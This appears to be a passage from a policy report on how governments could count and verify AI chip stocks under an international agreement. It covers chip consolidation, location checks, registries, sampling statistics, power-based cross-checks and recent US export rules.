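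Ansari points out that cloud companies' records do not cover chips that other organizations keep on their own premises. Mandated consolidation would not fully solve this problem. The MIRI paper acknowledges that a government could deliberately undermine the search for chips on its own territory, and therefore also relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

A legal duty to consolidate chips would still make violations easier to prove. Suppose an inspector finds 500 H100s in an unlisted warehouse. Under the draft agreement, that is a violation whatever the chips were doing. Under commercial concentration alone, keeping them there would be legal, and the other side would have to show that they had been used in a banned training run, which is much harder, especially if the owner has had time to delete the evidence.

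### The argument that concentration can substitute for a mandate

The case for relying on commercial concentration has four premises:

1. Most AI chips belong to a few companies.
2. Those companies know which chips they hold.
3. Governments can compel the companies to report their chips and admit inspectors.
4. The remaining chips are too few to matter.

If all four are true, ordering companies to gather their chips into monitored sites would add little, because a few companies already hold the chips and governments could inspect them where they are.

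Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, but all five are American. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would need the compute on the other's territory to have similarly few owners. Whether this is true of China depends on how much of the compute there belongs to the state, to companies the state directs, and to buyers of smuggled chips.

Companies plausibly know what chips they hold, because they paid for them and many bill customers for using them. How far a verifier could rely on that knowledge depends on whether the companies' inventories match chipmakers' delivery records and whether anyone has a complete inventory of a site that several companies share.

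A government's power to compel companies depends on its country's laws, including their reach over chips that a company keeps abroad. Relying on compulsion for verification also assumes that a rival government would believe the result. The MIRI paper predicts that China will assume the United States is hiding chips, and vice versa. A count that American companies give the American government does little to ease China's suspicion unless Chinese inspectors can check it.

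The claim that the remainder is too small is probably the weakest of the four. It depends on how many chips are outside the big companies, how easily their owners could hide or combine them, and how long a banned run would take. The MIRI draft points out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so the verifier's problem could get worse even as concentration increased. At the end of 2025, about 4.4 million H100e were outside the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. If the world's stock tripled and the share outside those companies fell from 22% to 10%, the number outside would still rise to 6 million.

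Even if every premise holds, commercial concentration can only partly replace mandated consolidation. The third premise already assumes a legal duty to report chips and admit inspectors, which is most of what mandated consolidation would require of a large data center. Commercial concentration might remove the need to move the chips, but the law would still be necessary.

### Whether the chips have to be brought together

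The MIRI researchers do not think centralization is desirable in itself. They say it might not be strictly necessary if governments had other ways to monitor chips, but existing chips have such limited security features that the only feasible alternative to centralizing them is to destroy them. Inspectors can't examine a chip without knowing where it is, and remote reporting software doesn't solve this because an owner can decline to install it.

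According to the MIRI paper, that could change once chips had secure monitoring mechanisms. Based on estimates that Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in 2024, the paper assumes that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready in months. Replacing enough old chips could take another four years, though the paper estimates that retrofitting would take only one or two if governments were already tracking the chips. On these figures, centralization would be a temporary measure lasting three to nine years.

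The case against mandated consolidation is that reporting and inspection would be enough without moving any chips. Belfield proposes usage reports, audits of the largest data centers, and a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identifier, backed by random audits. Companies that refused to take part could not buy the newest chips. That threat would work better on a company planning its next data center than on one that already had all the chips it needed. The chip counts and cameras that Scher and Thiergart described in 2024 would also leave the chips in place. A security processor could be added alongside existing chips later, and they estimated that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

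Avellar and Grunewald set out ten checks that they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They designed the checks for export controls but suggest that an AI agreement could use them too. Remote monitoring would run continuously, periodic video inspections would confirm its results, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or the risk was high. One of the less familiar checks is to ask an owner, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips while the rest stay in place. If an owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 50 of them would include at least one missing chip about 92% of the time.

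The MIRI draft also leaves the chips in place at data centers above 10,000 H100e, so its disagreement with Avellar and Grunewald is narrower than it seems and concerns how closely inspectors should watch the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for suspicious or high-risk cases, while the MIRI draft would require continuous on-site checks. They differ because Avellar and Grunewald have in mind a smuggling company, which has to worry about its own government, while the MIRI draft is designed for a state that is violating a treaty and can help the data center deceive inspectors.

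The disagreement over moving chips is mostly about small clusters. Inspecting 1,000 sites with 100 chips each takes far more work than inspecting one site with 100,000, so moving the chips to one site could be worthwhile even if each small site is easy to inspect. But authorities have to find the clusters before they can move them. In the MIRI paper's own ratings of the tools available to domestic authorities, only mandatory reporting is very useful at every size from 16 to 100,000 H100e. Honest reporting already provides much of what relocation is supposed to secure, and owners who lie about their chips won't hand them over either.

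### Progress on monitoring chips remotely

The MIRI draft identified no significant progress on secure monitoring since the 2024 estimates. There has been some progress since then, mostly on location verification.

The main technique for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have traveled more than 3,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can add delay to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. According to Ansari, one estimate is that setting up and running such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

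A sufficiently capable adversary could defeat the method by extracting the secret key and answering from another machine, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. The method also misses chips in transit or in a warehouse. Chips that were never registered receive no challenge, so the method is poor at finding what a country left off its declaration, though it is good for checking what the country did declare.

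Nvidia introduced a monitoring product called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and NVIDIA (2026) published a fuller description in May. The owner installs software that reports each chip's location, use and condition to a central service. Fleet Intelligence can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that no one has altered its configuration, but Nvidia offers this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation that includes the H100. The software can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

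Nvidia has since made it harder for cloud companies to decline to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia required cloud companies in the region to enroll as partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. It will also inspect some deliveries in person, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

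This helps because a count of hyperscalers would miss owners such as neoclouds. Coverage is still small, though. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. If those were all Blackwell chips worth about 2.5 H100e each, they would make up a little over 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. The system does not cover Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

US law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect the diversion of advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, though Nvidia never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip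 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense legislation, but it had not yet become law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

The bill leaves the dispute over on-chip mechanisms open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, under which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also count as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore choose on-site inspection and require no tracking technology. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. The bill also applies only to chips outside the United States, whereas an agreement with China would have to cover the American hyperscalers' domestic data centers as well.

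Older chips are a further problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that current hardware has no mechanisms for verifying location and that owners can't add them to chips without suitable firmware. That now looks too sweeping for recent Nvidia chips, some of which already have the necessary security features, but it still fairly describes many others. The paper notes that a developer could combine old, unregistered chips with new, tracked ones to push a training run past a legal limit unnoticed.

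Finding a chip is also easier than establishing what it has computed. Ansari considers software-based location checks a near-term prospect but says that reliable metering of a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of training and built-in off-switches are still at the research stage. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner with access to the firmware might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, a verifier would still need people or equipment inside a data center to know how it was using its chips.

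## Counting a country's chips through company records

A count of a country's AI chips could start from records that companies already keep. A registry of owners and locations needs no new hardware, and Scher and Thiergart rate one as highly feasible within a year. The initial count would be hard because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew in 2024, nobody had tracked them centrally. Much of the work would be matching records that different companies keep for different purposes.

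### From the factory to the asset register

An Nvidia chip often changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia may sell it to a server assembler, which builds it into a server and ships the server to the eventual owner, sometimes through a distributor and a reseller. To follow the chip, a verifier would need four sets of records:

1. The chipmaker's shipment records, with each chip's model, serial number and first buyer.
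2. The assembler's delivery records, which link each chip to a server, and the server to a customer and an address.
3. The owner's asset register, which gives the building and rack where each server stands.
4. Records of removals, such as sales contracts, return slips for faulty chips and certificates of destruction.

The assembler's records matter because a chipmaker may not know exactly where its chips end up. Nvidia estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and other data, according to its annual report. Epoch AI notes that about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, probably including the assembler Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from these customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. A verifier who relied only on Nvidia's invoices would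 therefore attribute many American and European buyers' chips to Taiwan.

Chips sold to smaller buyers are harder to trace. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous small firms all over the world. They consider tracing every chip infeasible and suggest tracing a random sample through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. They still rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. It should work better for hyperscalers, which presumably order in bulk through fewer intermediaries.

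The US government already holds some of this information. Exporters must file shipment details electronically, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, can read the filings. But these filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it still has. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs either. One exception is the Data Center Validated End User program, under which approved data centers must keep such logs and report twice a year.

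Even honest companies may record chips in different units. An assembler might ship a rack of 72 chips under one order number, and an accountant might enter the whole rack as one asset. The verifier would have to require a serial number for every chip, or it could lose track of 72 chips because of one wrong entry.

### The chip balance

Once the records describe chips in the same way, the figures for any period should balance:

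opening stock + receipts − removals = closing stock

Everything on the left comes from the company's books, and the closing stock comes from a physical count. The table shows a year's balance for an imaginary cloud company.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 500,000 |
| Receipts from assemblers | + 200,000 |
| Sales to other companies | − 30,000 |
| Retirements | − 10,000 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 660,000 |
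| Closing stock according to the physical count | 652,000 |
| Difference | 8,000 |

Nuclear inspectors do the same subtraction with uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Ansari also compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting.

Nuclear and chip accounting differ in what counts as a normal result. In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, some of the material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error, so the difference is rarely zero, and inspectors ask whether it is larger than those errors could explain. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest company's balance should be exactly zero once it has corrected clerical mistakes and found any chips in transit. The imaginary company might find 5,000 of its missing chips in a warehouse and another 3,000 on trucks. If it found none of them, the verifier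 would have reason to worry, because 8,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 36 days at the speed assumed earlier.

A simple count of chips would also miss cheating by substitution. If an owner replaces a Blackwell chip worth 2.5 H100e with an old H100, the count stays the same but the computing power falls by 60%. A verifier should therefore keep a separate balance for each chip model, and ideally track each serial number.

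Retirements are probably the easiest line to falsify. A receipt also appears in the seller's books and a resale in the buyer's, but a company that scraps its own chip may have the only record of it. Normal failure rates give a rough guide to how many retirements are plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the imaginary company would replace about 2,250 of its 500,000 chips a year, so 10,000 retirements would need an explanation. The company may have cleared out an entire generation of chips, as companies sometimes do. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet of 17,000 chips during 2023. The verifier could ask to see the scrapped chips before accepting the company's figure.

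The verifier calculates a country's balance by adding up its companies' balances. Sales between domestic companies don't change the national total, so the only receipts are imports and domestic production, and the only removals are exports and destruction. The verifier can still use domestic sales to check companies' records against each other. If a hyperscaler reports selling 5,000 chips to a neocloud, and the neocloud reports receiving 4,000, one of them has made a mistake or is lying. If the buyer is too small to have to report, the verifier can't make this check, and a legal sale removes all 5,000 chips from the count.

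The chip balance of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is in dispute. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, as Tom's Hardware reported, which implies that none are missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and both the United States and Singapore have been investigating. Someone independent of both companies could settle the dispute by comparing the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia shipped with those of the chips in the data centers.

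### Checking the register by random sample

Inspectors can test whether a register is accurate without examining all 652,000 chips. They can use a procedure that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes for detecting tampering, in which inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and the data center's operator gives them access. The paper also recommends short-notice visits at random times.

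Suppose that a fraction f of the entries is false, meaning that the chip on the list is missing or is not the chip described. One random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true entry, and n independent checks all do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, n must be about 3/f. The table gives the exact values of n and the number of false entries each f implies in a register of 500,000 chips.

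| Fraction of entries that are false | Checks for 95% confidence | False entries among 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 50 |

A small team could check 299 chips in a few days, and Belfield thinks that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a frontier training run needs so many chips. The register could still contain false entries after 299 clean checks, but if 1% or more of its entries were false, the inspectors would probably have found one.

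Whether 1% is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. One percent of 500,000 H100s is 5,000 chips, which would take 58 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. One percent of Google's 5 million H100e is 50,000 H100e, which would take six days. A verifier should therefore calculate f by dividing the number of missing chips that would matter by the size of the register. If 10,000 missing chips would matter, a register of 500,000 chips needs about 150 checks and one of 5 million needs about 1,500. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) found a similar relationship for a different kind of inspection, in which the verifier searches chips for saved copies of a model in training. For a forbidden run of a given size, the number of chips to inspect was roughly a fixed fraction of the total stock, and that fraction was smaller for larger runs.

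The formula makes several assumptions that an owner could try to break:

- **The inspector chooses at random.** If the owner can predict or influence the choice, it will make sure that those chips are present.
- **The checks are independent.** If an owner has 100 equally large sites and all the false entries are at one of them, an inspector who visits ten random sites has only a 10% chance of going to the right one, however many chips she checks there.
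- **The owner has no time to repair the list.** A company with a week's notice could borrow chips from elsewhere.
- **An inspector recognizes a false entry when she sees one.** If replicas like those in the Super Micro case fooled inspectors half the time, a register with 1% false entries would take 598 checks rather than 299.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest making replicas harder to use by reading serial numbers first and then cryptographically verifying the identity of powered-on chips. The cryptographic check takes more time, so inspectors would probably do it for only part of the sample.

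Honest mistakes are also a problem at the stricter levels. If a company replaces 0.45% of its chips each year and takes a month to update its register, about 0.04% of the entries will be wrong at any time. An inspector making 2,995 checks would expect to find about one wrong entry. An agreement that treated any false entry as a violation would often accuse honest companies, so it would need a procedure for investigating errors before anyone drew conclusions.

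### What a sample of the register misses

Sampling can test whether the entries in a register are correct, but it can't show that the register is complete. Chips the owner never listed don't count toward f, so no number of checks will find them. Under an agreement that limits how many chips each side may have, a party would usually want to declare too few, whereas a smuggler has to keep listing chips it has already sent elsewhere. Register sampling is therefore better suited to export controls than to such an agreement.

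Inspectors could partly make up for this by choosing chips in the building at random and looking them up in the register, which would reveal unlisted chips at any site they visit. For sites the inspectors don't know about, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies as well as technical checks.

A better option is to draw the sample from a list that the owner didn't write. In the earlier example, a state declares 200,000 chips and hides 20,000, while chipmakers' delivery records show 220,000. If inspectors choose serial numbers from the delivery records and ask the state to produce each chip, one in eleven will belong to the hidden site, and 32 checks are enough for a 95% chance of choosing at least one hidden chip. The state could still claim that the chip had failed or been sold, but it would need documents for that specific serial number.

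This works only if the delivery records give the right country. A ministry that bought through a foreign trading firm might have its chips listed under the firm's address. The verifier would then have to sample deliveries to other countries too. If the 20,000 chips were spread among 10 million deliveries worldwide, the verifier would need about 1,500 checks, and every country on the list would have to cooperate.

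### Checking chip counts against electricity

Chips need electricity to run, so a verifier can compare the number of chips at a site with its power capacity. CoreWeave is a good test case because it has disclosed both figures for some years.

CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI separately calculated 1,454 watts from the specifications of Nvidia's servers, a difference of about 1%. This is probably close to the method's best possible accuracy, since almost all of the new chips were from one generation and CoreWeave had disclosed both its GPU count and its capacity.

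For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips filled the additional 490 megawatts, and arrived at a running fleet of about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. It then compared this with Stargate Abilene, where it estimates that each megawatt supports 864 H100e:

850 MW × 864 H100e per MW ≈ 734,000 H100e

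The difference is about 47,000 H100e, or 6%. Epoch AI considers the two figures consistent, which is reasonable for a market estimate. A verifier would need a more precise figure, because 47,000 H100e could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. The gap is nearly six times the 8,000 chips missing from the imaginary company's books.

The check is also not fully independent. Epoch AI derived its chip count for 2025 from CoreWeave's power capacity, so both figures depend on the same 850 megawatts. If CoreWeave had overstated its capacity, both figures would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

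The comparison does test the assumed mix of chips, and the result is very sensitive to that mix. By Epoch AI's figures, 850 megawatts could run about 577,000 H100s, or about 409,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would equal roughly a million H100e. By the same arithmetic, 864 H100e per megawatt is low for a site full of Blackwell chips such as the B200. Some of Abilene's capacity may not have been in use yet, in which case the agreement to within 6% is partly due to luck.

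Epoch AI also checked the count against CoreWeave's revenue. The fleet it estimated would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But this estimate assumes that customers rented the chips 80% of the time. At 75%, the same fleet would have earned 6% less. A revenue check is therefore no more precise than the power check.

Neither method can count chips in storage. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including about 71,000 H100e still waiting for power. Epoch's methodology seems to misstate the number of GPUs waiting. It lists 79,000, but its totals of 520,000 GPUs owned and 497,000 running imply only 23,000. The larger number may be in H100e. The same mistake in an official declaration would add 56,000 nonexistent chips, which is another reason to declare physical chips rather than H100e.

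A verifier with access to the site could do better than Epoch AI. Inspectors could record the chip models, and the utility's meters would show how much electricity the site drew. Together, these records would put an upper bound on the number of undeclared chips that could be running there, but they would not cover a building on a different meter.

### Chips that companies make for themselves

Comparing a seller's records with a buyer's is an effective check because the two companies usually have different interests. A buyer won't pay for 10,000 chips and accept 9,000, and a seller wants to be paid for everything it ships. To hide chips from both sets of records, the two companies would have to falsify them together.

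The check is weaker for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The company that designs the chips also ends up with nearly all of them, so there is no sale to a customer to compare with the owner's register. This gap is large because TPUs alone amount to about 3.7 million H100e, or 18% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Google's TPUs are easier to count than Amazon's Trainium chips, because Google buys them through Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received roughly 2 million of them, which implies an average price of about $6,250. If the true average were 10% higher, the same spending would have bought about 180,000 fewer chips. Estimates based on Broadcom's revenue are therefore too imprecise for verification, but its delivery records, with quantities and serial numbers, could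 provide much of the missing check. Outsiders know less about Trainium, and in March 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate by more than a million chips.

Suppliers further up the chain could provide records for both companies. Three kinds would be useful:

| Supplier | What its records could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, which makes the silicon | Wafers produced for each chip design | The share of working chips per wafer varies and is secret |
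| Packaging plant, which joins silicon and memory | Finished units of each design | Some units fail later tests |
| Memory maker | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory delivered for each design | Several designs can use the same memory |

For example, if a foundry makes 20,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, the maximum is 1.2 million chips. If 70% of them work, the total is 840,000, and if 75% work, it is 900,000. That 60,000-chip difference is larger than many training clusters. The packaging plant's records can narrow the range, because the plant handles finished units one by one. If each unit needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 7.2 million stacks for the design, there can't be more than 900,000 units.

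TSMC makes the silicon and also does much of the world's advanced packaging, so its production and packaging records are not independent. The memory comes from different companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so their records would be the more valuable cross-check, although proposals for chip registries have concentrated on foundries. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and think monitors could follow new chips from there to the data center.

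BIS already requires foundries to submit quarterly reports on certain chip designers among their customers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. These reports cover who the customers are, so a chip count would need additional figures on wafers and finished units. It would also need data from past years to cover the TPUs and Trainium chips already in use.

### Registries and location checks so far

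Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry in 2023 to help enforce export controls. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* endorses the idea for controlling AI development more generally. Owners would have to report when they possess, transfer or decommission a chip, and these reports would provide the entries a chip balance needs. The paper argues that a registry works especially well against training runs spread over many sites, because they are less efficient than runs in a single data center and so need more chips. A developer would have more trouble finding enough unregistered ones.

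Belfield would have companies partly police the registry themselves by making the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it. An assembler would then want proof that its customer had received a chip, and the customer would want proof of any resale. Ansari also mentions a proposal to record serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make entries harder to alter later but would not stop a company from making a false entry.

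Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run a central registry and use it to choose chips for the random return requests described earlier. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, and could receive a temporary replacement. The offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Extending the registry to chips that foreign companies resell would be harder because it would depend on those companies and their governments.

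A verifier could use location checks to find out whether registered chips had moved between inspections. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. They estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the network of trusted servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. This is well above the estimate Ansari cites but small compared with the value of the chips, which can reach tens of billions of dollars in a single gigawatt-scale data center.

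The method is also easier to fool than the speed-of-light argument suggests. The limit it sets on a chip's distance is loose, because ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits at switches. If a verifier assumes typical delays to get a more precise location, an owner with a private fiber line could answer faster than expected and make a chip look closer to the server than it is. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary could take over one of the trusted servers and falsify its measurements. They recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and requiring owners to register each chip at a specific location, so that the system only has to confirm that location.

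On-site inspections could satisfy the pending Chip Security Act instead of location checks. Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option. An attestation is only a declaration, so an inspection or a location signal would still have to confirm it. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement, according to the text Rehman quotes.

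Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the largest pilot so far. Converge Digest reports that early users included the neoclouds Lambda and IREN, and that Nvidia offers the service for free. Nvidia has published the monitoring software's code, so outsiders can see what it collects. The software can read data but cannot change how a machine is set up, which should make owners more willing to install it. But Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it.

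Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States is meant to give the US government location data for audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. A neocloud in Malaysia would then be helping US officials count chips on Malaysian territory because Nvidia required it to.

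## Laws that make cloud companies report and act for governments

Neoclouds comply with Nvidia's reporting requirement because they want its chips. A government could require similar reports by law, including from companies that design their own chips. The United States has tried several times since 2023, mostly with measures aimed at foreign customers and foreign data centers, but none has given it a national chip inventory.

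### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers. They count as a provider any company that makes computing capacity available for AI, including companies like Meta that mainly supply themselves. They propose four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
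|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines | Prevents the theft of model weights |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of who used how much compute | Helps a government investigate a suspected unreported training run |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of what they do | Confirms that a customer reported a run above a legal threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access | Refuses chips to a developer without a required license |

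Airlines already have similar duties. They maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding for certain violations. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from record-keeping, so a cloud provider would keep records continuously but pass them to the authorities only when the law required it.

Record keeping is the most useful of these roles for counting chips, but the records Heim and colleagues describe are mainly about customers. Such records show only the minimum number of chips a provider has. If customers used 90 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, the provider must have had at least 125,000 chips. It could have had another 50,000 that were idle, in storage or used for its own work. A law designed to monitor customers would need a separate requirement that providers list their hardware.

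### What a provider knows about its customers

A cloud provider has to know whom to bill, but the name on the invoice may belong to a shell company or a reseller. "Know your customer" rules, which come from banking, require a company to verify who its customers are and often to find out who owns them.

The provider also knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long. From this it can calculate the most compute that the customer could have used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the chip's peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the limit is

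7.2 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the more realistic training speed assumed earlier, the total would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and if the chips were idle it would be zero. Billing records are therefore better at clearing customers than at convicting them. A customer who used fewer than about 1.4 million H100-hours could not have completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on that provider's chips, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. (A developer using a lower-precision format on newer chips could do more operations an hour, so the limit would need adjusting.)

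Providers can narrow the range with basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and think providers could probably develop ways to measure a customer's compute use and distinguish training from inference. A large training run tends to keep thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, whereas inference usually rises and falls with user demand. A developer might try to disguise one as the other, and Heim and colleagues list making these methods resistant to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

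A provider can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to prove such details without revealing anything else by using "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't read. The technique needs more research before providers can offer it for this purpose.

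### American attempts from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of their large AI clusters. Until Commerce set its own threshold, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 50,000 H100s. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would not have had to report any of them.

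President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as PPC Land reported in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which checks models rather than chips.

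Commerce had published two proposals under Biden's order. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to American customers who used frontier levels of compute. In September 2024 Commerce proposed quarterly reports from companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second or training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The revocation removed the order behind the quarterly reporting proposal. The customer-identification proposal also drew on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce may still be able to finish it.

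The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to using the big cloud companies as custodians. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to most of the world, but approved companies could have built data centers abroad without a license for each shipment. In return, an approved American company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. It could have placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. For a fleet the size of Google's at the end of 2025, 7% is about 350,000 H100e.

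To show that it had kept to a percentage, a company would have needed a figure for its whole fleet, so the limits would have given it a reason to compile a worldwide inventory, but also to overstate the total. If Google had declared 6 million H100e rather than 5 million, it could have placed another 70,000 in each of those countries. A party to an agreement limiting its total stock would be tempted to understate it.

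The rule never took effect in practice. Exporters were due to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026.

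The rescission also removed the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS had created in 2024 to approve trusted data centers abroad (BIS, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*). Members of the program had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the older, general Validated End User program survives.

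### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that is in force but open to public comment until January 19, 2027. It is the first American rule to make data centers abroad responsible on a large scale for who uses their chips remotely.

The main provision requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the usual training speed, that many chips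 would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provision also applies to chips already in place. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. Sites operated by American companies are not exempt. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that applying by then is not enough.

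Suppliers must find out how a data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The checks can extend to a customer's own customers, for instance when a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one. This goes further than the proposal by Heim and colleagues, which left out services that offer only finished models. BIS is also concerned with customers who provide models to Chinese companies.

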